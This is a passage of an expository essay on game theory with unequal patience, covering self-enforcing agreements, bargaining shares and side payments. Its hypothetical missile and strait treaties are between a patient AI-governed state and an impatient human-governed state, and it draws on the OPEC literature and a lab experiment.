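An arrangement can be good for both sides at the start and still fail later. Suppose the human-governed state in the strait example could guarantee itself 0.1 in any round by closing the strait and taxing a land route instead. The original schedule gives it an average of 0.88 but nothing after the sixth round, so from then on it would do better to close the strait. The AI-governed state can foresee this, so it has no reason to give up the first six rounds of tolls.

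The schedule therefore has to pass a test at every date, which economists call sequential individual rationality. Let mᵢ be the security level of party i. As Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, defines it, a plan passes if, for every party i and every round τ,

(1 − δᵢ)(gᵢ(τ) + δᵢgᵢ(τ + 1) + δᵢ²gᵢ(τ + 2) + …) ≥ mᵢ.

The left side is the party's average payoff from round τ onwards. Ordinary individual rationality requires this only for the first round.

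In a trade over time, the impatient party's remaining payoff falls as its good rounds run out, so it is most likely to fail the test late in the plan. The patient party's remaining payoff rises, so it is most likely to fail at the start. The strait schedule would pass if the human-governed state kept a tenth of the tolls after the sixth round. The averages would then be 0.89 and 0.66, and their total of 1.56 would be slightly less than before but still far more than 1.

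Lehrer and Pauzner showed that many plans fail this test "no matter how patient the players are". Greater patience usually makes agreements easier to keep, but it doesn't help when an agreement leaves a state with less than its security level. The state would then be better off under even the harshest punishment than keeping to the agreement, so the other side has nothing to threaten it with.

Greater patience also does not remove the difference between the two states. In this theory, both discount factors approach 1 while the states' relative patience stays the same, as happens when rounds get shorter. If the yearly factors are 0.95 and 0.7 and a round lasts a week, the factors per round are about 0.999 and 0.993. The first year still makes up 5 per cent of the total value for the patient state and 30 per cent for the impatient one. The states are still tempted to put the impatient state's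 benefits first, which leaves it with too little later on.

For two players who can observe each other perfectly, Lehrer and Pauzner proved that the test is essentially the only obstacle in this limit. The payoffs that self-enforcing agreements can provide become the same as those from plans that pass it. At lower discount factors, a state needs more than its security level, because it could also profit from one round of cheating. In the missile example with δ = 0.7, it needs an average of

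0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2

from each date onwards, although its security level is only 1. This is why it can repay no more than 0.8 out of its payoff of 3.

Faster detection would let the impatient state credibly promise more. If its partner could respond within a week, and the gains from cheating built up evenly over the year, the required average would fall to about 1.03. The impatient state could then promise to repay at a yearly rate of up to 1.97, more than twice as much as before. A good inspection system therefore helps the impatient state borrow and also discourages it from cheating.

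Underestimating the neighbour's patience is less of a problem than overestimating it. Cavounidis and colleagues proved that if a fixed plan keeps a party's remaining average payoff above a required level at every date, it also does so when the party's discount factor is higher. This is because a more patient party's valuation at any date is a weighted average of the less patient party's valuations at that date and later ones, so if all of these are above the required level, their average is too. A plan that passes this test for a neighbour with a discount factor of 0.7 therefore also passes if the neighbour is more patient, but it may fail if the neighbour is less patient.

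### How much each side can get

Lehrer and Pauzner's result doesn't determine how large the gains can be. Dasgupta and Ghosh worked out the limits when both parties are very patient but one is much more patient than the other. With a binding contract, each party could average nearly as much as it would get in its best single round. Without one, the more patient party can take only what leaves its partner with at least the partner's security level in the later phase.

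In their example, an uneven prisoner's dilemma, the players can earn at most 9 and 7 in a single round and can guarantee themselves 4 and 2. A binding contract could give them averages of 8.9 and 6.9, but no self-enforcing agreement can. If the second player is much more patient than the first, a self-enforcing agreement can give the first almost 9 and the second almost 5.4. The second player can average at most 5.4 in a phase that leaves the first with 4.

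For the missile payoffs, the same method gives limits of 5 for the human-governed state and 4.33 for the AI-governed state, compared with 3 each under equal restraint. To come close to these limits without side payments, the states would have to take turns exceeding the cap. The human-governed state would exceed it alone in an early phase. It would then always keep to the cap, while the AI-governed state exceeded it in two rounds out of every three. In this later phase, the human-governed state would average 1, its security level, and the AI-governed state would average 4.33. Two states with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.95 could not get this close to the limits, because the human-governed state would cheat unless it received at least 2.2.

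Few governments would sign a missile treaty that let the two sides take turns breaking the limit. A steady cap with side payments would shift benefits over time in the same way, and it would be easier to inspect and to explain to the public.

### More parties and imperfect information

*A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting* (Chen and Takahashi, 2012) extended Lehrer and Pauzner's theorem to any number of players. A folk theorem describes which payoffs self-enforcing agreements can provide when players are patient enough. With several parties, those who punish a cheat may need a reward for doing so. If the cheat has the same interests as one of the punishers, that punisher's reward also benefits the cheat, which makes the punishment much weaker.

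Chen and Takahashi therefore required that no two players have equivalent preferences over the whole course of the game. Unequal patience can help meet this condition. Two allies might want the same outcome in every round, but if one is more patient, they will disagree about when the good rounds should come. The other parties can use this difference to reward one without rewarding the other equally.

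Sugaya's paper deals with parties that cannot see each other's actions but all see the same imperfect evidence, such as published satellite images. The theorem still holds if the evidence meets two conditions. First, it must help show which of any two parties is more likely to have cheated. The agreement can then shift future benefits from the likelier culprit to the other party, which deters cheating without wasting anything. Second, when the others are punishing one party, the evidence must help show whether each of them is doing its part. Economists already knew these conditions were sufficient for equally patient players, and Sugaya showed that they are also sufficient when patience differs.

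Images that showed extra missiles near the border but gave no clue about whose they were would fail the first condition. The states could then respond only by punishing both sides, which would destroy some of the benefits they were trying to share.

These proofs show that suitable agreements exist, but not all of them specify what the parties should do. Dasgupta and Ghosh constructed the strategies explicitly. In the early phase of their plan, the parties follow a fixed schedule that gradually brings each party's remaining gains to a level at which ordinary threats can deter cheating. If one party cheats during this phase, the others hold it to its security level for a set number of rounds, and then everyone returns to the point in the schedule where the breach occurred. The punishers receive their reward only after the early phase ends. A state that has taken an advance can therefore delay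 its repayments by cheating, but it cannot cancel any of them.

Dasgupta and Ghosh also showed that players' relative patience can limit how much each of them gets. In one of their games, one player can gain 2 in each round while the other two lose 0.5 each. Every player's security level is 0. In self-enforcing agreements, the least patient player can average almost 2, the next almost 1.5 and the most patient almost 1. The more patient players have to wait for their turn, and then must still leave those who went first enough to keep them in the agreement. Each average uses that player's own discount factor, so a patient player can have a lower average than an impatient one even if it gains 2 in many more rounds.

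Trades can be hard to negotiate when the benefits come in indivisible units. Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, studied two players who must give a single prize to one of them in each round, without using a lottery. A tiny change in what the patient player demands can cause a sudden drop in the most that the impatient player can get, and finding that maximum is computationally very hard. If both discount factors are below one half, the players cannot gain from trade at all, because no number of later prizes makes up for losing the present one. Finely divisible payments avoid these problems, which is a reason to use money where possible.

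### Do people make these trades?

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people would find such bargains for themselves. They recruited 204 participants at Princeton University and paired them. In each round, each player chose one of two actions. If their choices matched one way, the first player got 6 points and the second got 1. If they matched the other way, the payoffs were reversed. If they failed to match, both got nothing.

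The chance of another round again served as the discount factor, but each player now had a separate chance of remaining in the game, such as 30 per cent for one and 90 per cent for the other. Both players kept choosing actions in blocks of 12 rounds and learned only at the end of each block whether and when their own payoffs had stopped counting.

Each participant was in only one of four groups and played ten games, each with a new random partner. The two players could chat freely before every game, knew each other's chances of continuing, and could see all past moves. The results below are from the last five games.

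| Players' chances of continuing | Participants | Pairs that took turns | Pairs that traded early rounds for later ones | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 42 | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 90% and 90% | 46 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 40% and 30% | 56 | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 90% and 30% | 60 | 1% | 93% | 6% |

When one player was much more patient than the other, nearly every pair traded early points for later ones. The impatient player got 6 points per round for the first two or three rounds, and the patient player got 6 in every round after that. Every pair that agreed on such a plan kept to it.

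The average payoffs explain why the plan was attractive to both:

| Plan, with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.9 | Impatient player | Patient player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin every round | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Take turns, impatient player first | 4.85 | 3.37 | 8.2 |
| Impatient player first for two rounds, then the patient player | 5.55 | 5.05 | 10.6 |
| Impatient player first for three rounds, then the patient player | 5.87 | 4.65 | 10.5 |

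The two-round plan gives the highest total. At a discount factor of 0.3, the first two rounds make up 91 per cent of the game's value for the impatient player, whose payoff is therefore 6 × 0.91 + 1 × 0.09 = 5.55. Any constant or randomized split would give the pair a total of at most 7.

Most of the pairs that traded chose the three-round plan instead (70 per cent, against 29 per cent for the two-round plan). The third round lowered the patient player's expected score by about 4 points and raised the partner's by less than half a point. Perhaps patient players thought the loss was worth a quick agreement, since they could still expect about 46 points from the game and their partners only about 8. Fairness does not seem to have been the main reason. Fewer than 5 per cent of participants in this group mentioned it when they explained their choices, and a separate test of generosity barely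 predicted how people played.

Even a small difference in patience helped players coordinate. When both players had a 30 per cent chance of continuing, each badly wanted the first round, and 10 per cent of the chats ended without agreement. When the chances were 40 and 30 per cent, over 99 per cent of the chats reached agreement, and the less patient player usually went first. These pairs also mismatched less often. More of them took turns than made the more efficient trade, but they lost little by this, because at those discount factors the trade raises the total only from about 7.3 to 7.5.

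These results show that people can recognize a trade over time and agree on its terms without being told to look for one. They are much weaker evidence about whether an impatient state would repay an advance, because each outcome that a pair agreed on in the experiment was already stable within a single round. Once the patient player's turn came, the impatient player could either accept 1 point or refuse to match and get nothing, so giving way required no sacrifice.

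The later concession also cost very little. An impatient player had less than a 3 per cent chance of still being in the game by the fourth round, so letting the partner have the better outcome in that round cost the player about one cent on average at the experiment's exchange rate. In theory this should make no difference, because the small chance reduces the value of every remaining option equally. But a government still in office when repayments fall due bears the full loss.

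The chats probably helped too, but the effect of talking beforehand remains unknown. Agranov and colleagues suggest further experiments with no communication, or with more of it. In each of the two groups where both players were impatient, seven pairs agreed to take turns, but one player in each pair broke the agreement within the first two rounds. In 11 of these 14 pairs, the partner retaliated in the next round.

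A missile cap would be a much harder test. A human-governed state that owed 0.8 per round would have to accept 2.2 when it could get 5 by cheating, and it would face the same choice in every later round.

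## Who bears the cost of the difference in patience?

In the missile example, a working cap is worth 4 per round to the two states together, because each gets 3 instead of 1. They can use side payments to split this gain unequally. Theories of bargaining imply that the impatient state gets less if both states are certain to keep the agreement, but theories of enforcement imply that it has to get more if either state can break the agreement later.

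### Haggling favours the patient side

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a prize. If one rejects an offer, it must wait a round to make its own, and neither gets anything in the meantime. Once they agree, the division is final.

Each proposer offers just enough to make accepting as good as waiting. Let x be the share the AI-governed state (δ = 0.95) keeps when it proposes, and y the share the human-governed state (δ = 0.7) keeps when it proposes. Then

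1 − x = 0.7y and 1 − y = 0.95x.

Solving the two equations for any pair of discount factors gives

proposer's share = (1 − δ of the other side)/(1 − product of the two δs).

If the AI-governed state proposes first, it keeps 0.3/0.335, or about 90 per cent, and leaves its neighbour about 10 per cent. If the human-governed state proposes first, it keeps 0.05/0.335, or about 15 per cent. The parties agree on the first offer in both cases, so neither waits. The impatient state accepts a small share because it would lose more by waiting.

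Making the first offer matters less when offers follow each other quickly. If these are yearly discount factors and the states can exchange offers every few days, the human-governed state gets about 13 per cent whichever state goes first.

### An impatient member needs a bigger share

Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, studied two companies that fix prices and differ in patience. They sell the same product and agree to charge the price that brings the highest joint profit. Call that profit 1 per round, and let s be one company's share. By charging slightly less than its partner, a company can take the whole market for one round. The agreement then collapses, and competition drives both companies' profits to zero. A company therefore keeps to the agreement only if

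s/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or s ≥ 1 − δ.

A company with a discount factor of 0.95 needs 5 per cent of the market, while one with 0.7 needs 30 per cent and one with 0.4 needs 60 per cent. Two companies' minimum shares total no more than 100 per cent of the market as long as their discount factors add up to at least 1.

The same minimum shares apply to the missile cap. A state that breaches the cap gets 4 more in that round than it would under mutual defection, and the total gain from mutual restraint is also 4 per round. A state with a share s of that gain can receive 4s every round or take 4 once, so it needs a share of at least 1 − δ to keep to the cap. For the mildly impatient state, this means a payoff of at least 2.2 per round, the same minimum that limited how much it could repay on an advance.

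The severely impatient state needs at least 3.4 from each round of restraint to keep to a cap. It would break a cap that gave each side 3, but would comply if the AI-governed state also transferred 0.4 to it after each such round. That would leave the AI-governed state with 2.6, more than twice the 1.2 it needs. A cap can therefore hold even with this neighbour, but the patient side has to give up part of its share.

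### When the minimum share decides the outcome

A split of 90 to 10 would be worthless to the AI-governed state if its neighbour broke the agreement in the first round. *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson, 2006) combines Rubinstein's bargaining model with the price-fixing game. Two companies bargain by alternating offers and then play the game, and they may propose only divisions that both would keep to.

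The table shows what a human-governed state would get under these rules from an AI-governed state that proposes first and has a discount factor of 0.95.

| Human-governed state's δ | Share from haggling alone | Share needed to prevent cheating | Share when both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 10% | 31% |
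| 0.95 | 49% | 5% | 49% |

When the human-governed state's discount factor is below about 0.82, it gets the minimum share needed to keep it cooperating. This minimum falls as the state becomes more patient, so a more patient state gets less. Above that point, bargaining determines the share, and a more patient state gets more. A state near 0.82 gets the least, because it is patient enough to cooperate for a small share but too impatient to hold out for a larger one.

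The impatient side does slightly better if it proposes first. At δ = 0.7 it gets 33.5 per cent, because the AI-governed state would have to wait a round for its 70 per cent, which is worth 66.5 per cent to it today.

Harrington had reached a different division for patient companies. Andersson explains that Harrington used the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. With fixed shares, patience only multiplies each side's total gain by a constant, which doesn't change where the product is highest. Two companies with discount factors above one half therefore split the market equally, however much their patience differs. So the theory firmly supports the minimum share, but how the parties divide the rest depends on how they bargain.

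The detection lag also affects the split. Suppose the gains from cheating build up evenly and offers come quickly. With a yearly discount factor of 0.7, the impatient state's minimum share is 30 per cent if its partner takes a year to respond, 16 per cent if it takes six months and 9 per cent if it takes three. Once the lag falls below about four and a half months, the minimum is less than the 13 per cent that the impatient state would get from haggling. Better inspections make the agreement safer, but they also let the patient side keep more of the gains, so an impatient government could have a selfish reason to resist them.

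All these calculations assume that shares stay fixed. In Liu (2024), *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, companies can change their shares, and the less patient ones start with the largest share of the market and gradually give it up to the more patient ones, as in the trades over time described earlier. Liu attributes this shift to a conflict between fairness and efficiency. The impatient side's larger share may therefore be temporary.

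### A long future makes states hold out for better terms

In Andersson's model the parties agree at once, but real negotiations can take years. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) pointed out that states nearly always have to choose one of many possible treaties and then stop each other from breaking it. Earlier theorists had mostly argued that a longer future helps cooperation by making retaliation more damaging. Fearon showed that it also gives states a reason to hold out for a better treaty.

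In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, but both would rather have either deal than none. Each waits for the other to give in, and both bear the costs of having no agreement until one does. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a breach is detected after a delay and punished permanently.

If both deals are enforceable and neither state gives in immediately, the expected delay is

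D/(r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)).

Here D is the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without an agreement, and r is their yearly discount rate, which is close to zero for very patient states. If cooperation is worth 1 per year, the deals split it 70/30 or 30/70, and each state loses 0.5 per year until they agree, then two states with yearly discount factors of 0.7 would take about eight months on average to agree. At 0.95 they would take almost five years, and at 0.99 about 25 years.

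Patient states wait longer to concede because they highly value many years of better terms and lose little from a day's delay. Two AI-governed states could therefore spend decades arguing over an agreement they would have kept easily. Fearon adds that an international institution may also delay agreement, since states bargain harder over rules they expect to last.

The formula assumes that both states are equally patient. If their discount rates differ, the same reasoning oddly implies that the patient state is more likely to concede in this kind of equilibrium, because an impatient state will keep waiting only if its partner is likely to give in soon. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.7 and the deals above, the patient state would concede first about 87 per cent of the time. This prediction is fragile, because the game also has equilibria in which one state gives in immediately, and it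 could be either one. By contrast, when the parties can propose any division, as in Rubinstein's model, the patient side does better.

The model also implies that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement that nobody could enforce. The serious negotiations in the historical record are therefore mostly ones where enforcement looked manageable, so bargaining will seem to be the main obstacle. Evidence on cartels fits this. In a survey that Andersson quotes, Levenstein and Suslow found that bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes and were much more likely than secret cheating to undermine collusion.

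Lopsided deals are also harder to enforce in Fearon's model, because the state with the worse terms has more to gain from a breach. The more a state would lose without a deal, the worse the terms it will tolerate, and a state that would lose little will keep only an agreement that favours it. An impatient state that badly needed the missile cap might therefore accept less than its discount factor alone would suggest.

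### Do impatient oil producers get better terms?

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has provided the main test of these ideas on real states. It sets limits on its members' oil production to keep the price up. Each member gains if the others hold back, but is tempted to pump more itself.

In *Rewarding Impatience*, Blaydes (2004) applied a simple version of Fearon's model to how OPEC divides its profits. In the model, states that discount the future more heavily receive better production offers beyond a critical threshold. Blaydes concluded from evidence on the members that they were in the range where this holds. OPEC let relatively poor, populous and unstable countries produce more than their agreed amounts.

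We can reasonably expect such governments to be impatient. Adelman (2005) argued in *Oil producing countries' discount rates* that oil-producing states plan over short horizons because they have already committed most or all of their income, like heavily indebted companies. They also depend on a single volatile source of revenue and face political risk.

Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on 'Rewarding Impatience'*, reported computer-related errors in Blaydes's statistical work and re-estimated the models without them. Goodrich then added further control variables and country fixed effects. The fixed effects give each country its own baseline, so the estimates depend on changes within a country over time, not on lasting differences between countries. This is a demanding test of Blaydes's idea because a country that is poor and populous one year is usually still poor and populous the next.

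In a reply, *'Rewarding Impatience' Revisited*, Blaydes (2006) pointed out that Goodrich's criticism concerned the statistical tests in the last part of the article, not the theoretical model.

This exchange does not undermine the model, since errors in a statistical analysis cannot affect a mathematical argument. The original estimates are a poor basis for saying how much extra oil a given amount of impatience would bring a country. Even if poor and unstable members do get generous treatment, impatience may not be the reason.

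Okullo and Reynès (2016), in *Imperfect Cartelization in OPEC*, found a similar pattern in a simulation where every producer had the same discount rate. A cartel that maximized its total profit would make its smallest, highest-cost producers cut back most. In the simulation, these producers instead received disproportionately large quotas, because they would otherwise have had too little reason to take part. If small, high-cost producers also tend to be poor, a researcher could easily attribute their large quotas to impatience rather than to their bargaining position.

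OPEC members may also exceed their quotas for strategic reasons. Ghoddusi, Nili and Rastad (2017), in *On quota violations of OPEC members*, describe violations as the norm and offer a model in which countries build spare capacity to bargain for a higher quota. They are then tempted to use that capacity to exceed the quota they get. If the quotas hardly restrain anyone, a country that exceeds its quota may not be receiving a concession.

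Poverty is also an imperfect measure of impatience in an oil state. In an analysis of 76 countries for the Economic Research Forum (2025), Farzanegan found that people in richer countries tend to be more patient, but dependence on oil reduces patience. A rise of one standard deviation in oil revenue as a share of the economy lowered patience by 0.17 standard deviations, so a rich oil exporter could be less patient than its income suggests. The survey measured the patience of citizens, and their governments may be more or less patient.

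Even with a good measure of impatience, the evidence would be hard to interpret, because impatience does not always lead a country to pump more oil. Adelman noted that a high discount rate pushes extraction both up and down, and the net effect depends on costs. An impatient government wants revenue soon, but it may be unwilling to pay for new wells that take years to earn back their cost. The OPEC evidence is consistent with impatient states getting better terms, but it is too weak to establish that they do.

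### Threats about the future work better on patient states

Patience can also be a weakness when one side makes threats. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) studies a game between farmers and sheriffs. A sheriff can see how patient a farmer is, invests in the means of punishment and demands part of the harvest. The farmer grows a crop and then pays or refuses. The sheriff punishes refusal one period after the payment is due.

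A farmer with discount factor δ will pay at most δ times the harm that the sheriff threatens. If the harm is worth 10, farmers with discount factors of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4 will pay up to 9.5, 7 and 4 respectively. Sheriffs also invest less in punishing farmers who won't pay much. If a sheriff's costs rise with the square of the harm, the sheriff will demand more than five times as much from the most patient of these three farmers as from the least patient.

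In Levine and colleagues' game, the patient side is weaker because it is more afraid of a later punishment. They contrast this with Rubinstein's model, where the patient side is stronger because it can comfortably wait for a reward.

But impatience has a drawback, because impatient farmers also invest less in their own crops. Levine and colleagues modelled a population in which types that collect more wheat in total become more common. Sheriffs evolved towards patience. Under some conditions, a stable mixture of patient and impatient farmers could survive. The population as a whole would have done better with patient farmers, who grow more, and impatient sheriffs, who spend less on coercion.

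A human-governed state might make a similar threat against an AI-governed neighbour. Suppose it demanded a single payment now and threatened otherwise to abandon the missile cap for ever from the next round. The AI-governed state values that loss at 38, as calculated earlier, so it would rather pay any smaller sum. An impatient state would pay far less to avoid the same loss.

A threat must also be believable, and the human-governed state would suffer too if the cap collapsed, so it might well keep restraining itself even if its neighbour refused its demand. The AI-governed state has a reason to refuse, because it could expect further demands if it gave in once. The danger is therefore greatest when the human-governed state would lose little by carrying out its threat, or when it needs the AI-governed state's restraint less than the AI-governed state needs its restraint.

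### The motive to appear impatient

If a state can get better terms by being impatient, it may pretend to be impatient. Suppose that a human-governed state with a true discount factor of 0.7 convinced its AI-governed neighbour that the figure was 0.6. Under Andersson's rules, if the AI-governed state proposed first, it would offer the human-governed state 40 per cent of the gains instead of 30. In the missile example, this would raise the human-governed state's payoff from 2.2 to 2.6 in every round.

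A state can also gain by pretending in the other direction. A state with a true discount factor of 0.85 would get 22 per cent, but it would get 49 per cent if its neighbour believed the figure was 0.95, and 60 per cent if its neighbour believed it was 0.4. States therefore cannot simply trust a neighbour's claim to be patient or impatient, and the uncertainty about discount factors discussed earlier may come partly from deliberate bluffing.

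Any government can claim to be impatient, so a sensible neighbour would look at how it behaves when it has no reason to pretend. The neighbour might check what interest the government pays to borrow, whether it maintains its dams and whether it sets money aside for pensions. Similarly, Levine and colleagues suggest that a sheriff might infer farmers' patience from how their parents behaved. They note that impatience protects a farmer only if it is real and the sheriff can see it.

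Feigning impatience can also reduce the loan a state is offered. In the earlier example, the AI-governed state would lend at most half as much to a neighbour if it believed the neighbour's discount factor was 0.6 instead of 0.7. A state therefore has a reason to look patient if it wants a large sum early, and to look impatient if it wants a larger fixed share.

A government could go further and make itself impatient. It might shorten terms of office, spend future revenue in advance or give control of the agreement to an official who cares only about quick results. An AI-governed state might do this more convincingly if its controllers could lower the AI's discount factor and let the neighbour inspect the change. But unless the state could confine the change to this one agreement, it would make its other decisions impatiently too, and invest too little.

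### Is it wrong to reward impatience?

Giving the impatient state a larger share can look unfair. The patient state has done nothing wrong, yet it accepts less than an equal share because its neighbour cares less about the future. If the neighbour's leaders are impatient only because they expect to lose office, the extra payments may serve their private interests and do little for the citizens who remain after they leave.

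A more impatient state needs larger payments to keep it from breaching, but by its own valuation, the minimum share leaves it no better off than a less impatient state. In the missile example, the mildly impatient state's minimum gain is 1.2 per round, which is worth 1.2/0.3 = 4 to it in total. The severely impatient state's minimum gain is 2.4 per round, which is worth 2.4/0.6 = 4 to it. Both totals equal what either state could take in a single breach.

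The AI-governed state also gains far more than its neighbour by this measure. Even if it keeps only 40 per cent of the gains, the 1.6 it receives per round is worth 32 to it, compared with nothing if the cap fails. It may resent the terms, but it would be foolish to refuse them if no better agreement could last.

The worry that such terms will encourage impatience is more serious. A government with a discount factor of 0.7 would value the severely impatient state's share at 2.4/0.3, or 8, twice the value of its own minimum share. It would gain by pretending to be that impatient, or by appointing someone who was. A patient state can reduce this incentive by tying payments to things that are hard to fake, such as a neighbour's income or the cost of dismantling its missiles. It can also shorten the detection lag, which lowers an impatient state's minimum share and so reduces the gain from imitating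 one.

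## Can the patient side keep the impatient side restrained by paying first?

The severely impatient state (δ = 0.4) keeps to the missile cap if it gets 0.4 per round on top of an equal split. The AI-governed state can easily afford this, but it has to decide when to pay. Paying a generous sum upfront looks attractive because the neighbour values early money most and the AI-governed state can wait for its return. The mildly impatient neighbour discussed earlier repaid its advances out of its gains from restraint, but here the payment would have to be the neighbour's reason for restraint.

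### One large payment

Suppose the AI-governed state pays its neighbour 100 when the two states sign the agreement. The neighbour then chooses between restraint for ever, which is worth 5, and a breach, which is worth 5.67. It keeps the 100 either way, so it compares 105 with 105.67 and breaks the cap in the first round. A payment of 1,000 would also fail, because it would add the same amount to both options.

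A single payment can work if it changes what restraint or a breach is worth. For example, it might fund the removal of launch sites, which could cut the immediate gain from a breach to 1.3, the level at which even this neighbour keeps to the cap. It might also help the neighbour's government survive. If the government is impatient because it has a 60 per cent chance of losing office, cutting that chance to below 50 per cent would make it patient enough to show restraint. In both cases, the payment lastingly changes the neighbour's situation, so it doesn't depend on gratitude.

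### A payment in every round

Alternatively, the AI-governed state can pay a smaller sum, s, in every round for as long as the neighbour complies. A breach then ends both the payments and the AI-governed state's restraint.

If the AI-governed state pays after it has seen the neighbour keep to the cap, the neighbour gets R + s in each round of restraint. It complies if

R + s ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or s ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP − R.

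With the missile payoffs, this is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 − 3 = 0.4.

If the AI-governed state pays at the start of each round, the neighbour already has that round's money when it decides about its missiles. A breach costs it only the later payments, so the condition becomes

R + δs ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or s ≥ ((1 − δ)T + δP − R)/δ.

The payment needed is now 0.4/0.4 = 1, or two and a half times as much.

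This is because a payment at the start of the second round rewards restraint in the first. It arrives one round late, so the neighbour values it at only 40 per cent of its size. The first payment doesn't reward any restraint.

Paying 0.4 after every round costs the AI-governed state 8 in total, by its valuation, and leaves it 32 better off than without a cap. Paying 1 before every round costs it 20 and leaves it only 20 better off. The neighbour gains little from the extra expense. It values the whole arrangement at 6.67 if paid before each round and 5.67 if paid after, a difference equal to the first payment.

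Early payments therefore restrain this neighbour only if more payments follow and each one depends on its conduct. A large gift at the start doesn't reduce the later payments, so the AI-governed state would still have to pay 0.4 after every round even if it had already given 100.

Paying afterwards also requires quick inspections. If inspectors need a full round to confirm that the neighbour complied, the payment arrives at the start of the next round and has to be 1 again. If they need a quarter of a round, the payment has to be about 0.5.

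### How much the patient side will pay

The AI-governed state can cheat too. If it pays after each round, it could break the cap and keep the money. As calculated earlier, it needs at least 1.2 per round to prefer keeping the deal, so 3 − s must be at least 1.2, and the payment s can be at most 1.8.

If the patient side pays before each round, it has already spent that round's money when it decides about its own missiles, so breaking the cap would save it only the later payments. The condition becomes 3 − 0.95s ≥ 1.2, and the limit on s rises slightly to about 1.9.

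| Neighbour's δ | Payment needed after each round (limit 1.8) | Payment needed before each round (limit 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7, too much |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6, too much |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 16, too much |

Paying after each round can work with neighbours whose discount factors are as low as about 0.05, but paying before each round works only down to about 0.34, so it would barely help beyond the severe case.

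A more patient payer would hardly change this. Mutual restraint is worth only 2 more per round to the AI-governed state than mutual defection, so even a perfectly patient payer would not give more than 2. Paying first would then still fail with any neighbour whose patience is below one third, because the recipient's impatience makes early payment too expensive.

### Why a patient payer should not delay

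*On-call jobs* (Bird and Frug, 2021) studies a similar problem in employment. Difficult tasks arrive at random, and a worker can do or refuse each one. The manager can pay only a small amount at any moment, so the reward for a task must be spread over time. The manager can make binding promises, but the worker is free to quit. This rules out paying in advance, because a worker who already had the money could leave before the next task.

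If the manager is more patient than the worker, the best contract starts paying as soon as the worker has finished a task. A worker who has to wait will want a larger sum, and the increase outweighs what the manager gains by holding on to the money. If the reward comes t years late but has to be worth the same to the worker, the manager's cost rises by a factor of

(δ of the manager/δ of the worker)ᵗ.

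If the manager's yearly discount factor is 0.95 and the worker's is 0.7, delaying the reward by a year adds 36 per cent to its cost to the manager. If the worker's is 0.4, a year's delay multiplies the cost by almost 2.4. In that second case, if a task benefits the manager twice as much as it costs the worker, a reward that comes more than about ten months late would cost the manager more than the task was worth.

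Under the best contract for a patient manager, the worker gets the highest possible wage for a fixed period after each task. A new task restarts that period, and any time left from the old one is not added on. The manager can pay only so much at once, so cancelling the old promise frees money to reward the new task.

Such a contract works only if the manager can see the tasks arrive. A worker who is still receiving a reward would rather not have another task, and would hide it if possible. *A theory of front-line management* (Bird and Frug, 2025) studies a later version in which workers can hide tasks. The manager then has to reward each task in full, so promises accumulate, but a patient manager still starts paying immediately.

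A state might face the same difficulty if it paid its neighbour to hand over smuggled missile parts. The neighbour could keep quiet about parts it found, so the state would have to give it full credit for every find it reported.

Bird and Frug also found that when the two sides differ in patience, they gain less from large, rare tasks than from small, frequent ones. This suggests that a patient state could buy a little restraint every month more cheaply than a major act of disarmament every few years. However, the comparison with states is loose because no court would hold an AI-governed state to its promise to pay, so the limit on what it is willing to pay matters.

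### Starting small

A state that doesn't know how impatient its neighbour is can begin with an agreement that covers very little. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson 1999; journal version 2002) studies partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They choose together how much is at stake, then decide separately whether to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time. Partners who want to cooperate can do so no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

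The low stakes protect the honest side by tempting a bad partner to cheat early. Watson's outline of the research project gives arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples. Watson notes that countries rarely make a huge agreement quickly, because a country that carried out its side would face disaster if the other cheated.

Suppose the AI-governed state offers 0.4 after each round of restraint, and its neighbour's discount factor could be 0.4 or 0.1. The offer is enough to keep a neighbour with a factor of 0.4 restrained, but one with a factor of 0.1 would need 1.6. Under a full cap, the AI-governed state would get 0 instead of 1 in the round when the less patient neighbour cheated. If the first stage covered only a tenth of the missiles, with a tenth of the payment, it would lose 0.1 in that round rather than 1.

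The stakes must not grow too fast, or the bad partner will behave well at first and cheat later. In the first stage, the neighbour with δ = 0.1 would gain 0.4 from a breach, compared with having no cap. If the next stage covered all the missiles, waiting would be worth 0.64 to the neighbour, because it would get 0.24 at once and 4 in the next round, which it values at 0.4. It would therefore comply in the first stage and cheat when the stakes were ten times as high. If the stakes only tripled, waiting would be worth 0.36, so it would cheat immediately and reveal its type.

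In this example, the stakes at each stage must be less than four times those at the previous stage to expose a neighbour with δ = 0.1. A neighbour with δ = 0.3 is harder to expose because it is more willing to wait. The stakes could then grow by no more than a third at each stage, so they would take eight or nine rounds to rise from a tenth of the missiles to all of them. The AI-governed state can go this slowly because it loses little from the delay.

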